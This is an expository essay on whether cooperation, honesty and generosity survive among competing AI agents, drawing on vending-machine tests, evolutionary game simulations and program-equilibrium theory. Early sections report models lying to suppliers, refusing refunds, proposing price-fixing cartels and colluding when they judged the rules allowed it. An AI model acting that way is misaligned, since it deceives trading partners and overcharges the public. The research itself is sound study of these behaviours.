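*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents competing for contracts also drifted towards deceit. Deceit can help win contracts because clients choose a bidder based on its promises and see the work only later. If a contract would bring $1,000 in profit and an exaggerated promise raises the chance of winning it from 30% to 50%, the lie earns the bidder an extra $200 on average. A client could remove that gain by paying only after checking the work.

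### What punishment would change

The Vending-Bench Arena has a way to report misconduct, but no authority acts on the reports. Suppliers and customers can also do little to check what a model tells them. Stronger punishment would make lying less profitable, but how much less would vary greatly depending on who imposed it.

Customers can punish a seller only by warning others or by withholding purchases they would otherwise have made. Suppose a vending machine makes 65 cents on each bottle and refuses a refund of $2.15. If the disappointed customer would have bought four more bottles, the refusal saves the machine $2.15 but loses it $2.60 in profit. If the customer is a tourist who would not have returned anyway, the machine saves the $2.15 and loses no later purchases from that customer. Public reviews could give tourists the same influence as regular customers if tourists read them before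 buying the cheapest drink.

Competitors can punish a broken agreement, but a mild response achieves little. In the earlier example of the $2.15 price floor, three machines might sell a total of 90 bottles a day.

- While all three keep the agreement, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50 a day.
- A cheat that charges $2.14 sells all 90 bottles and makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10 for that day.
- If the others match $2.14 the next day, each machine makes $19.20. The cheat is then only 30 cents a day worse off than under the agreement, and would take 127 days to lose what it gained.
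- If the others cut their price to $1.60 and the cheat has to match it, each machine makes $3 a day. The cheat has lost its gain by the third day.

Harsh retaliation therefore works, but it hurts the machines that retaliate as much as the ones they punish. In this case it would also enforce an agreement to overcharge the public. Whether AI systems can make agreements that help people and resist cartels that harm them is a separate question.

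Suppliers have a simpler remedy than punishing buyers who lie about competitors' prices. If a buyer says a competitor charges $1.00 for a soda, the wholesaler could ask to see the invoice. An honest buyer could send one in seconds, but a lying buyer would have to forge one, which is riskier, so the lie would stop working.

Courts can make up for catching few liars by imposing penalties much larger than the profit from a lie. If a false quote saves $350 on a thousand sodas and courts catch one such lie in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $7,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. Andon Labs identified many of the lies by reading the models' reasoning, which suppliers never saw. A court that could obtain records of this reasoning would catch more liars and could impose smaller penalties.

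Some evidence suggests that the prospect of punishment affects what models do. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because joining was "risky and probably against the rules", but colluded in another game after deciding that the simulation allowed it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude because it thought integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both models would refuse to collude under strict enforcement, but only Sonnet's reason would still apply if enforcement stopped.

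Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, but it was willing to lie to suppliers and propose cartels. Andon Labs speculates that Fable's limits depended on how easily others could detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it would do. If so, heavier penalties for obvious fraud might push such models towards subtler kinds.

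If penalties kept competitors from profiting by lying, an honest AI could compete on ability. The penalties would not offset the 1% that the generous AI gives away, because a competitor could legally keep that share.

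## Does cooperation last in populations of AI agents?

The vending tests measured what each model earned, but they did not give high earners more copies or low earners fewer. Other researchers have added that step by having AI agents play a social dilemma many times, copying the ones that do well, and seeing which kinds remain. Cooperative agents usually survive when they deal with a few partners whose behavior they can remember, but selfish agents take over in large anonymous groups.

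### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the first of these experiments in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units. In every round, one agent in each pair chose how many units to give, and its partner received twice that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, so only third parties could repay a gift. Each donor saw how much its partner had last given, and how much that gift's recipient had given before receiving it.

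After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each agent would finish with 10 units if nobody gave, while the average would be 30,720 if everybody always gave everything.

Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. Cooperation succeeded in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Cooperation may need a minimum level of initial trust, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

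The experiment also doesn't show whether selection caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may tend to write generous strategies regardless of which agents survive. Choosing survivors at random in some runs would have distinguished between the two explanations, and Pilgrim and colleagues later included such a control in their simulated market.

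### Twelve agents and three attitudes

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested two models with a different design. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated it in 2026 with four newer ones: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works as follows:

1. A model writes 25 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under each of three instructions: to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. A model then turns each strategy into a computer program.
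2. Twelve agents, each with one of these attitudes, all play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. For each match, an agent draws one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random.
3. The simulation copies one agent, with a probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This is a Moran process.
4. The agents play again, and the process continues until all twelve have the same attitude.

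If scores made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would be proportional to its starting numbers. Zúñiga Bolívar tested three prompt styles with each of the four models and ran 500 simulations of each combination. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over.

| Starting population | Expected from chance | Without errors | With 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
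| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive agents always did worse than chance, even when they started with a large majority. With errors and an aggressive majority, nine of the twelve combinations were still below 67% and the other three were above it. The two older models gave similar results. From an even start without errors, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of their runs.

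Aggression failed mainly because aggressive agents scored so badly against each other. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the strategies from a plain description of the game, two aggressive agents averaged 1 point a round each, while two cooperative agents averaged 2.98. When an aggressive agent played a cooperative one, each averaged 1.89, because the cooperative agent soon stopped letting itself be exploited. In an evenly divided population, a cooperative agent would therefore outscore an aggressive one on average.

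ChatGPT-4o wrote better aggressive strategies. Aggressive agents averaged 1.81 against each other, while cooperative agents scored 1.55 against them. When eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, these scores work out to an average of 1.94 for each of the three attitudes. Aggressive agents took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly the two-thirds expected by chance.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91% as much as the cooperative ones, up from 61%. They took over from an even start 23% of the time, up from 2%. But the rewritten aggressive strategies were also less aggressive, with two of them now averaging 2.43 points against each other, so part of what spread was cooperation.

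Random errors helped aggressive agents in every combination that started evenly. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because a player can no longer be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Errors also damaged cooperation directly. Under two of the three prompt styles, the scores of pairs of cooperative agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies fell from nearly 3 points a round to about 2. The error rate was 10%, ten times the rate in the earlier tit-for-tat example.

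Several features of the design favour cooperation. Neutral agents behaved much like cooperative ones, so an "even" start effectively had eight cooperators and four aggressors. The models also wrote conditional strategies, which mostly began by cooperating and then roughly copied the other player. Because agents drew their strategies at random, the simulation compared the average aggressive strategy with the average cooperative one. In a real market, agents could copy the most profitable way of exploiting others, which might do far better than the average of 25.

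A cooperative agent's toughest rival may be one that simply maximises its own payoff, rather than an aggressive one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studied agents that wrote programs their opponents could read. It started with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents, and used the replicator equation to calculate which would spread. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones, the payoff maximisers usually displaced both other types.

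Results also vary between companies and between generations of models, so a finding about one model is weak evidence about its successor. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models Zúñiga Bolívar tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most aggressive, but OpenAI's older GPT-4o was the least cooperative in the donor game. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports similar differences among models from Chinese laboratories.

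### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues turned to larger groups in 2026. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games. The instructions for collective strategies asked for altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial ones, while those for selfish strategies used words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested".

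The first game is the public goods game described earlier, in which the pot doubles and everyone shares it. In the second, each player can keep one unit or give it up to help prevent a disaster, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group gives. In the third, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which stops growing back if too many of them take as much as they can.

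The simulation had 512 users, each with an AI assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In every generation, the assistants played four games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each user then compared earnings with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. Occasional random changes kept every combination available. The table shows averages over 100 runs, from the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0%, the lowest total the group could have earned, to 100%, the highest.

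| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Collective assistants would have averaged about 50% if users had copied one another without regard to earnings. Even in groups of four, they exceeded that in only one of the three games, and in groups of 64 they fell far below it in all three.

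Selection in these simulations was fairly weak. A user would copy a peer with the largest possible earnings advantage 73% of the time, and one with the largest possible disadvantage 27% of the time. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to earnings, the collective share in groups of 64 fell to between 3% and 6%. When they made users a quarter as sensitive, it rose only to between 23% and 36%.

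Large groups hurt cooperators partly because each contribution returns less to the contributor. In the public goods game with 64 players, it returns only about 3% of a unit.

Second, cooperators in large groups are less likely to be grouped only with other cooperators. If half of all assistants are collective, one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely collective, and its members will earn more than most other players. This is a weak form of group selection. In a group of 64, the chance that every member is collective is less than one in ten billion billion.

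Third, nobody can punish a particular cheat. Players see only how many others cooperated in the last round. If 63 players contribute to the pot and one does not, each contributor ends up with 1.97 units and the free rider with 2.97. The contributors can respond only by holding back too, which hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. In a repeated game between two players, the same response harms only the cheat.

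The labels are only a rough guide to behaviour. The strategy most typical of Claude's collective set always contributed if at least half of the others had contributed in the previous round. It became less likely to contribute as that share fell, but still did so a quarter of the time when nobody else had. When Willis and colleagues tested the collective strategies against every possible history in a short public goods game, Gemini's cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's.

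Gemini's selfish strategies, however, managed the forest well in groups of four. When users were most sensitive to earnings, these strategies spread to 87% of the population and welfare reached 94%. A population can therefore cooperate even when most of its members use strategies labelled selfish. Conversely, an assistant that a user has told to be altruistic may give very little, which matters more for the generous AI.

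### Foragers with a moral character

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a richer world, in which agents that mostly used GPT-5-mini lived as prehistoric foragers. They could gather plants, hunt together, share food, send messages, rob, fight and have children. They lost health over time and from injuries, and died if it ran out or if they reached old age. They remembered one another and used those memories to decide whom to trust.

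Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types:

- Universal agents cared about everyone, whatever the others were like.
- Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar care.
- Kin-focused agents cared about their families and treated everyone else as a means to an end.
- Selfish agents cared only about themselves. They had children but did not look after them.

The table shows how many runs had at least one agent of a given type alive after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

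| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents did best when no agent could see another's type. In that setting, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative neighbours for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents avoided this mistake by helping everybody, and they quickly earned a reputation that brought help in return. This lends some support to the idea that unconditional generosity can leave an agent better off when it is hard to judge the character of others.

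The samples are very small, however. If hiding types had no effect on universal agents, and they still survived eight of these twelve runs, they would survive all four hidden runs by chance about one time in seven. Survival is also a poor measure of resource share, because a type with one starving member at step 80 counts the same as a type that owns nearly all the food.

The selfish type's failure is weaker evidence than it seems that an unscrupulous AI would fail. Newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from a parent, which selfish parents did not provide. Selfish agents also attacked each other when food was scarce. An unscrupulous AI would have no reason to neglect its own copies, so it would be more like the kin-focused type, which survived the most baseline runs. Kin-focused agents did well partly by accepting help from universal agents and using the surplus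 for their own families. They again did best when Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

The prompts set each agent's character, and children inherited it unchanged. A second model could identify the agents' types 89% of the time from descriptions of their behaviour, so the agents mostly acted as instructed. The simulation therefore tests whether a fixed character survives and leaves out the possibility that a generous AI survives by giving less.

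### Six players and a shared disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) compared five models as their makers supply them, without telling them to be kind or selfish. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 units, so a fair share was 20 each. If the fund reached the target, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability that the researchers varied from 0% to 100%.

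Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of its copies nearly always missed the target. Grok 4.20 paid 35 or more of its 40 units at many risk levels, often continuing to pay after the fund was full. The researchers measured what each model earned in mixed groups, then calculated which models would spread if agents copied high earners.

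Which model selection favoured depended on the size of the population. In a population made up of a single group of six, it favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random. In a population of 30, with players meeting in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight.

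For example, suppose Qwen pays 18 units, its partners pay 20 each, and the group fails because it is 2 units short. At a 90% risk, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and each partner 2. Qwen has ruined everyone, including itself, but is still ahead of its partners. In a larger population, players in groups where everyone pays the fair share keep 20 units each, far more than Qwen or its partners.

This resembles the earlier result about extortion, which does well only where a few competitors are measured against each other. Huynh and colleagues kept the group size at six and varied the size of the surrounding population, whereas Willis and colleagues varied the group size and kept the population fixed. A large population of small groups can therefore help cooperators even though large groups hurt them. The favoured model could also change when selection was weak or when the researchers left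 out one of the candidates.

Grok came closest to giving without conditions, and every other model earned more than Grok when they shared a group. Some of them paid less when Grok was present. But much of Grok's spending was closer to waste than generosity, since it helped nobody by going into a fund that had already met its target.

The other models' contributions were also partly habit, since four of the five contributed even when there was no risk of disaster. Once the instructions stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini cut its contribution from about 20 to 1.4. At a 90% risk, both still contributed their fair share. A single line from a customer can thus remove cooperation that doesn't raise the model's own payoff while leaving the rest intact.

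### Why the results disagree

Zúñiga Bolívar noted that the results from twelve agents are in tension with those from hundreds, but did not settle whether population size or the way agents copied each other caused the difference. The experiments also differ in several other ways.

| Study | Who plays together | What agents know about others | How they can respond to a cheat | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
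| Vallinder and Hughes | Pairs that never meet again | Recent gifts | Give it less | Written advice |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025, and Zúñiga Bolívar | Pairs, for 1,000 rounds | Every past move | Defect against it alone | An attitude |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Groups of 4 or 64 | How many cooperated | Stop contributing, which hurts everyone | A model and an attitude |
| Zhou and colleagues | A small band of foragers | Names, memories and sometimes types | Refuse help, exclude or fight | An inherited character |
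| Huynh and colleagues | Groups of six | Each player's payments | Stop contributing, which hurts everyone | A model |

Group size has the clearest effect, because Willis and colleagues changed it while keeping the strategies and the copying rule the same. But the pot always doubled, so contributors in larger groups also got back less of each unit they put in. If the pot in a group of 64 had grown 32-fold, contributors would have got back half of each unit, as they do in a group of four. Testing this would show how much of the collapse came from group size alone.

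Anonymity probably also matters, though nobody has tested it separately in these large groups. A second experiment could let players see who had contributed and exclude free riders from the next group. If collective assistants then recovered, the main problem would be their inability to single out free riders. The six players in Huynh's game could see who had contributed but couldn't act on this without hurting the whole group, so identifying free riders may not be enough if players can't exclude them.

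More information helped cooperation in the donor game. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only their partner's last gift, without the history behind it, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. The history lets a donor tell whether a partner was stingy to a generous agent or to a stingy one. Among the foragers, however, universal agents survived more often when others had less information.

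Cooperation also depends on which agents interact. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents in networks and let their prompts evolve over 100 generations of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation survived in every network and was highest where a few agents had many connections and most had only a few. Where every agent was connected to every other, or all links ran through one central agent, cooperation fluctuated sharply and cooperative agents no longer tended to earn more. Prompt language also affected cooperation, and agents with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection.

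In the twelve-agent simulations, errors made aggressive takeovers more common in every evenly balanced case, but cooperative and neutral agents together still won most of those runs. The large anonymous groups collapsed even without such errors, so something else must explain that result.

Finally, most of the experiments copy successful individuals or types of agent, not whole groups. A June 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, described by Huynh and colleagues, tested both approaches on evolving prompts. The prompts collapsed into defection when the best individuals spread, but stayed prosocial when whole groups competed. A company that keeps or replaces entire teams of agents based on team results would be closer to group competition than one that ranks agents against their teammates.

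### What real deployments look like

Each experiment resembles only part of the AI economy. The large anonymous groups are most like the earlier example of AI assistants that share an online service, since none of the assistants knows who the others are. Willis and colleagues point out that something similar has already happened, when programs gathering training data for AI companies overloaded small websites that host code. An AI that held back on such a site would lose out to those that didn't, and would do little to keep the site running.

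Trade between businesses is closer to the matches between pairs. A purchasing agent can keep records on every supplier and stop buying from one that cheats. But few buyers and suppliers deal with each other 1,000 times, and a buyer that expects to place three orders has much less reason to behave well. Records also stop being useful if a cheat can open an account under another name.

Teams of agents inside a company are more like the foragers, since they know one another, exchange messages and can exclude a bad partner. Their dispositions would usually be hidden, as in the setting where universal agents survived every run. But the selfish foragers revealed themselves by robbing and attacking others. A patient rival that behaved well until a large opportunity arose would be much harder to detect.

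Perhaps the most realistic part of the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues is that users copy each other's assistants. People hear that a friend's assistant gets good results, and they may switch to the same model or borrow its instructions without knowing its exact strategy. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching, and any preference for an assistant that treats others well. All three would slow the spread of selfish assistants, and the last could reverse it if enough users had that preference.

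The population might also contain fewer competitors than it seems to, since all the copies of one model may count as a single competitor. If there are few competitors, and investors or customers judge companies mainly against each other, a company can gain from an action that harms it, as long as its rivals are harmed slightly more. Huynh's single group of six shows what can happen as a result.

AI models already differ enough in altruism for selection to favor some over others. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) had 225 agents choose where to live in a city of nine districts. An agent could often make itself happier by moving to a district that was already slightly crowded, but this made the city as a whole worse off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the city first, even when they were worse off as a result. OpenAI's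 o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put themselves first, but became much more altruistic when a shared message board let agents promote social norms. No agent gained or lost copies, so the experiment doesn't show which models would spread under selection.

### Adding a gift to outsiders

In all of these games, cooperation helps only other players, not people outside the game, who can't repay a gift or punish an agent for not giving. The scores from the twelve-agent simulations can still give a rough idea of how the 1% gift would fare.

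Suppose a cooperative agent gives 1% of its points to outsiders, and the simulation copies agents according to the points they have left. Against aggressive rivals, the gift hardly matters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's plain strategies and an even start, cooperative agents averaged 2.59 points and aggressive ones 1.64, so a cooperative agent could give away over a third of its points and still be ahead. An AI that is good at cooperating may therefore be able to give away a lot and still compete with rivals that are bad at it.

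A more dangerous competitor is one that cooperates just as well and gives nothing to outsiders. The giver then always has 99% of its competitor's score. In a Moran process with N agents, of which i are givers, the probability that givers take over is:

(1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N))

Suppose a giver's score is 99% of its competitor's. In a population of twelve with six of each type, givers take over the population 48.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the gift. In a population of 1,000 with 500 of each, they take over less than 1% of the time. Chance has less influence in a large population, so even a 1% difference in score usually decides the outcome.

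Cooperators could protect the givers by shunning anyone who doesn't give, but Chassang found that such a norm is not stable in the long run. A finite population in which new variants keep appearing will eventually spend most of its time in some other state. His agents follow inherited principles, so the threat of punishment cannot make a selfish agent change its behaviour. Punishment can only reduce the number of selfish agents, and the agents that punish them must meanwhile continue to bear the loss from giving.

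## Can rival AI systems be held to agreements?

Unlike the selfish agents in Chassang's model, an AI system that can read an agreement and foresee a penalty might change its behaviour to avoid the penalty. If an agreement bound every competitor to give at the same rate, the generous AI could keep giving without falling behind.

### A levy that everyone pays

Suppose the two systems from the first example both agree to give 1% of their output, or 0.1 units, to people in need. Each then ends the first year with 109.9 units. Their shares stay at 50%, and would at any percentage they both gave, because both systems still grow equally fast. Bostrom's tax had the same effect, but it needed a government to collect it. Rivals with no government above them would have to hold each other to the agreement.

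Suppose there are ten systems of equal size and one secretly contributes nothing. Its share rises from 10% to only 10.008% in the first year, but reaches 13% by the time its resources have doubled 44 times. With a levy of 10%, it would reach 70%. Huynh and colleagues similarly prove that, in their game of a shared disaster, a player who contributes less than another can expect to earn more, whether or not the group reaches its target, unless failure is certain to destroy everything.

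The nine honest systems could protect the recipients by raising their own gifts from 1% to 1.11%, but they would then fall behind slightly faster. They could also agree that each gives only while all the others do. The evader would then gain almost nothing, because its advantage would end at the next audit. But the people who depended on the levy would then receive nothing from it, and an evader that didn't care about them would not mind. To bring in such a rival, the others would have to make something it wants, such as trade, conditional on contributing.

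The levy also has to cover everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits more broadly, and asks when such schemes would reduce competitive pressure. If a levy applied only above a certain level of profit, it would slow the leader but not the runner-up, so their shares would change.

### Programs that read each other

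One way to tie a promise to a reward is to let computer programs make the deal. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two players who each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. He proposed this one:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This program works even if the players never meet again, whereas tit-for-tat works only if there are future rounds in which to retaliate.

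The program could also include a levy, for example by cooperating in trade and sending 1% of the proceeds to people in need. Even a selfish AI would then pay, because a player that left the levy in its program would have 2.97 units, while one that deleted it would no longer match its partner and would get at most 1.

Unfortunately, the same method can also enforce many other outcomes, including unfair ones. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in this game. One player could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperated only a third of the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 4.33, and neither could do better by changing its program. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Reading each other's code lets the parties enforce a fair levy, but they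 still have to agree on one.

Exact matching is also fragile, because one extra space in the text makes both programs defect. A program could instead run a copy of its rival, see what the rival does and do the same. Two such programs would simulate each other forever unless each had a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and a program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind respond the same way to rivals that behave the same way.

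### Proof in place of matching

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) feared that programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would split into groups that defect against each other. They studied an alternative called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise, so no other program can exploit it as long as its mathematics is sound.

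When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. It applies when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable. In that case, the system can prove the statement itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, so S will be true.
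3. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are in different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits unconditional cooperators, taking 5 and leaving them 0. So the generous AI should not treat its rivals with the unconditional kindness it shows to people.

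PrudentBot's reasoning does not protect people who cannot inspect an AI's code. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. Nobody owes the virus a favour for not mutating into something worse, because its behaviour doesn't depend on how people would treat it. They add that if someone cared enough about the virus, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. People who can neither reward nor punish an AI are in a similar position, and only an AI that cares about them has a reason to treat them well.

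Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs using computer-checked proofs. It matches a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The suspicious program always wins, so a program that gives rivals the benefit of the doubt can be exploited. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the suspicious program gains 3 and the trusting program loses 1.

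They also varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. When programs could learn more, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and selection favoured more of it.

### What a rival's code leaves out

Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. Before relying on a rival's code to enforce a levy, the generous AI would have to know that:

- the code on display is the code that is running;
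- the code will pay in every situation that is likely to arise;
- the rival will not rewrite it or build a successor that ignores it;
- the rival has no output, copies or partners beyond the code's reach.

AI models can already often tell from a short program's code whether it will cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether models could identify, from the code of 239 strategies, which ones would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the names of the strategies hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. At 88%, a system that had to judge ten rivals would get them all right only 28% of the time, if its errors were independent. Newer models would probably do better, but rivals could also write more misleading code. In the same study, agents told to deceive wrote programs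 with feints, but earned little more than their opponents. Most programs stopped reading each other's code after the first round of submissions and relied on past behaviour.

An AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers, so it is far harder to read than a short program. Rivals could therefore put a simple payment program that everyone could read in charge of a shared account. It would collect the levy regardless of the models' goals.

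But the payment program could collect only from money passing through the account. If one of the ten systems hid half of its output, it would pay half the levy, and its share would grow from 10% to about 11.5% over 44 doublings. Its code might not reveal a data centre it owned under another name. To find that, the other systems would need other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and physical inspections.

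### Records, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of keeping AI models cooperative. It told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. It then calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most points.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everybody defects to 100% if everybody cooperates.

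| Arrangement | How it works | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no agreement | 7% | 2% |
| Long reputation record | New partners each round, who see a player's past and its partners' pasts | 23% | Not calculated |
| Short reputation record | New partners each round, who see only a player's own past | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% | 99% |
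| Mediator | Players may let a third party choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

A contract works by changing the payoffs. Suppose the two players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 3 to the cooperator. The defector's payoff then falls from 5 to 2, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 3. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. A mediator can get a similar result by cooperating on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defecting on behalf of a player if only that player delegates.

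The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough. Most gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. This is encouraging evidence that an unscrupulous rival would keep a well-designed agreement, at least if it gained from it. However, the experiment enforced every contract automatically and at no cost, and enforcement is the hardest part in practice. It also included no outsiders who could receive a gift.

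The weak results for reputation are more worrying, since a levy without a court would depend on records of who had paid. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, even though in theory a sufficiently detailed record can support full cooperation. Longer histories seemed to reduce cooperation further, although the margins of error overlap, and similar information had helped in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that when two players have a dispute, everyone else has to judge it correctly.

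Where records do work, excluding an evader can hurt it much more than it hurts each of the others. Suppose each pair of the ten systems makes a deal every year that is worth 2 units to each side. If the other nine refuse to deal with an evader, each of them loses 2 units a year, while the evader loses 18, far more than the 0.1 units it saved by not paying. But the others have to know which system evaded. Willis and colleagues, whose agents were anonymous, note that reputation is harder to use in games with many players than in games between two.

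### When sanctions help and when they do harm

The Anh Han of Teesside University and his colleagues have modelled sanctions in a series of papers on AI development races, beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round of a race, a team can follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, but a team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose its gains.

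Let p be the chance of disaster, and suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast. The table shows a team's average gain per round, counting only the prize and using the prize per round of a safe race as the unit.

| | Other team is safe | Other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 1.5(1 − p) | 0.75(1 − p) |

If p is 50%, an unsafe team gains 0.75 against a safe one and 0.375 against another unsafe one. Skipping precautions is therefore the better choice in either case, but two unsafe teams gain less than the 0.5 that two safe ones would. The outcome depends on the risk:

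- Below 33%, teams do better if they all skip precautions, and selection favours skipping them.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if all were safe, but selection still favours skipping precautions.
- Above 78%, selection favours safety without any help.

According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe team reduces unsafe conduct when the risk is in the middle range, but it also suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests punishing only teams that promised to be safe and then broke the promise. Teams in a low-risk race can then decline to promise without being punished, while teams that would gain from mutual safety have a reason to promise.

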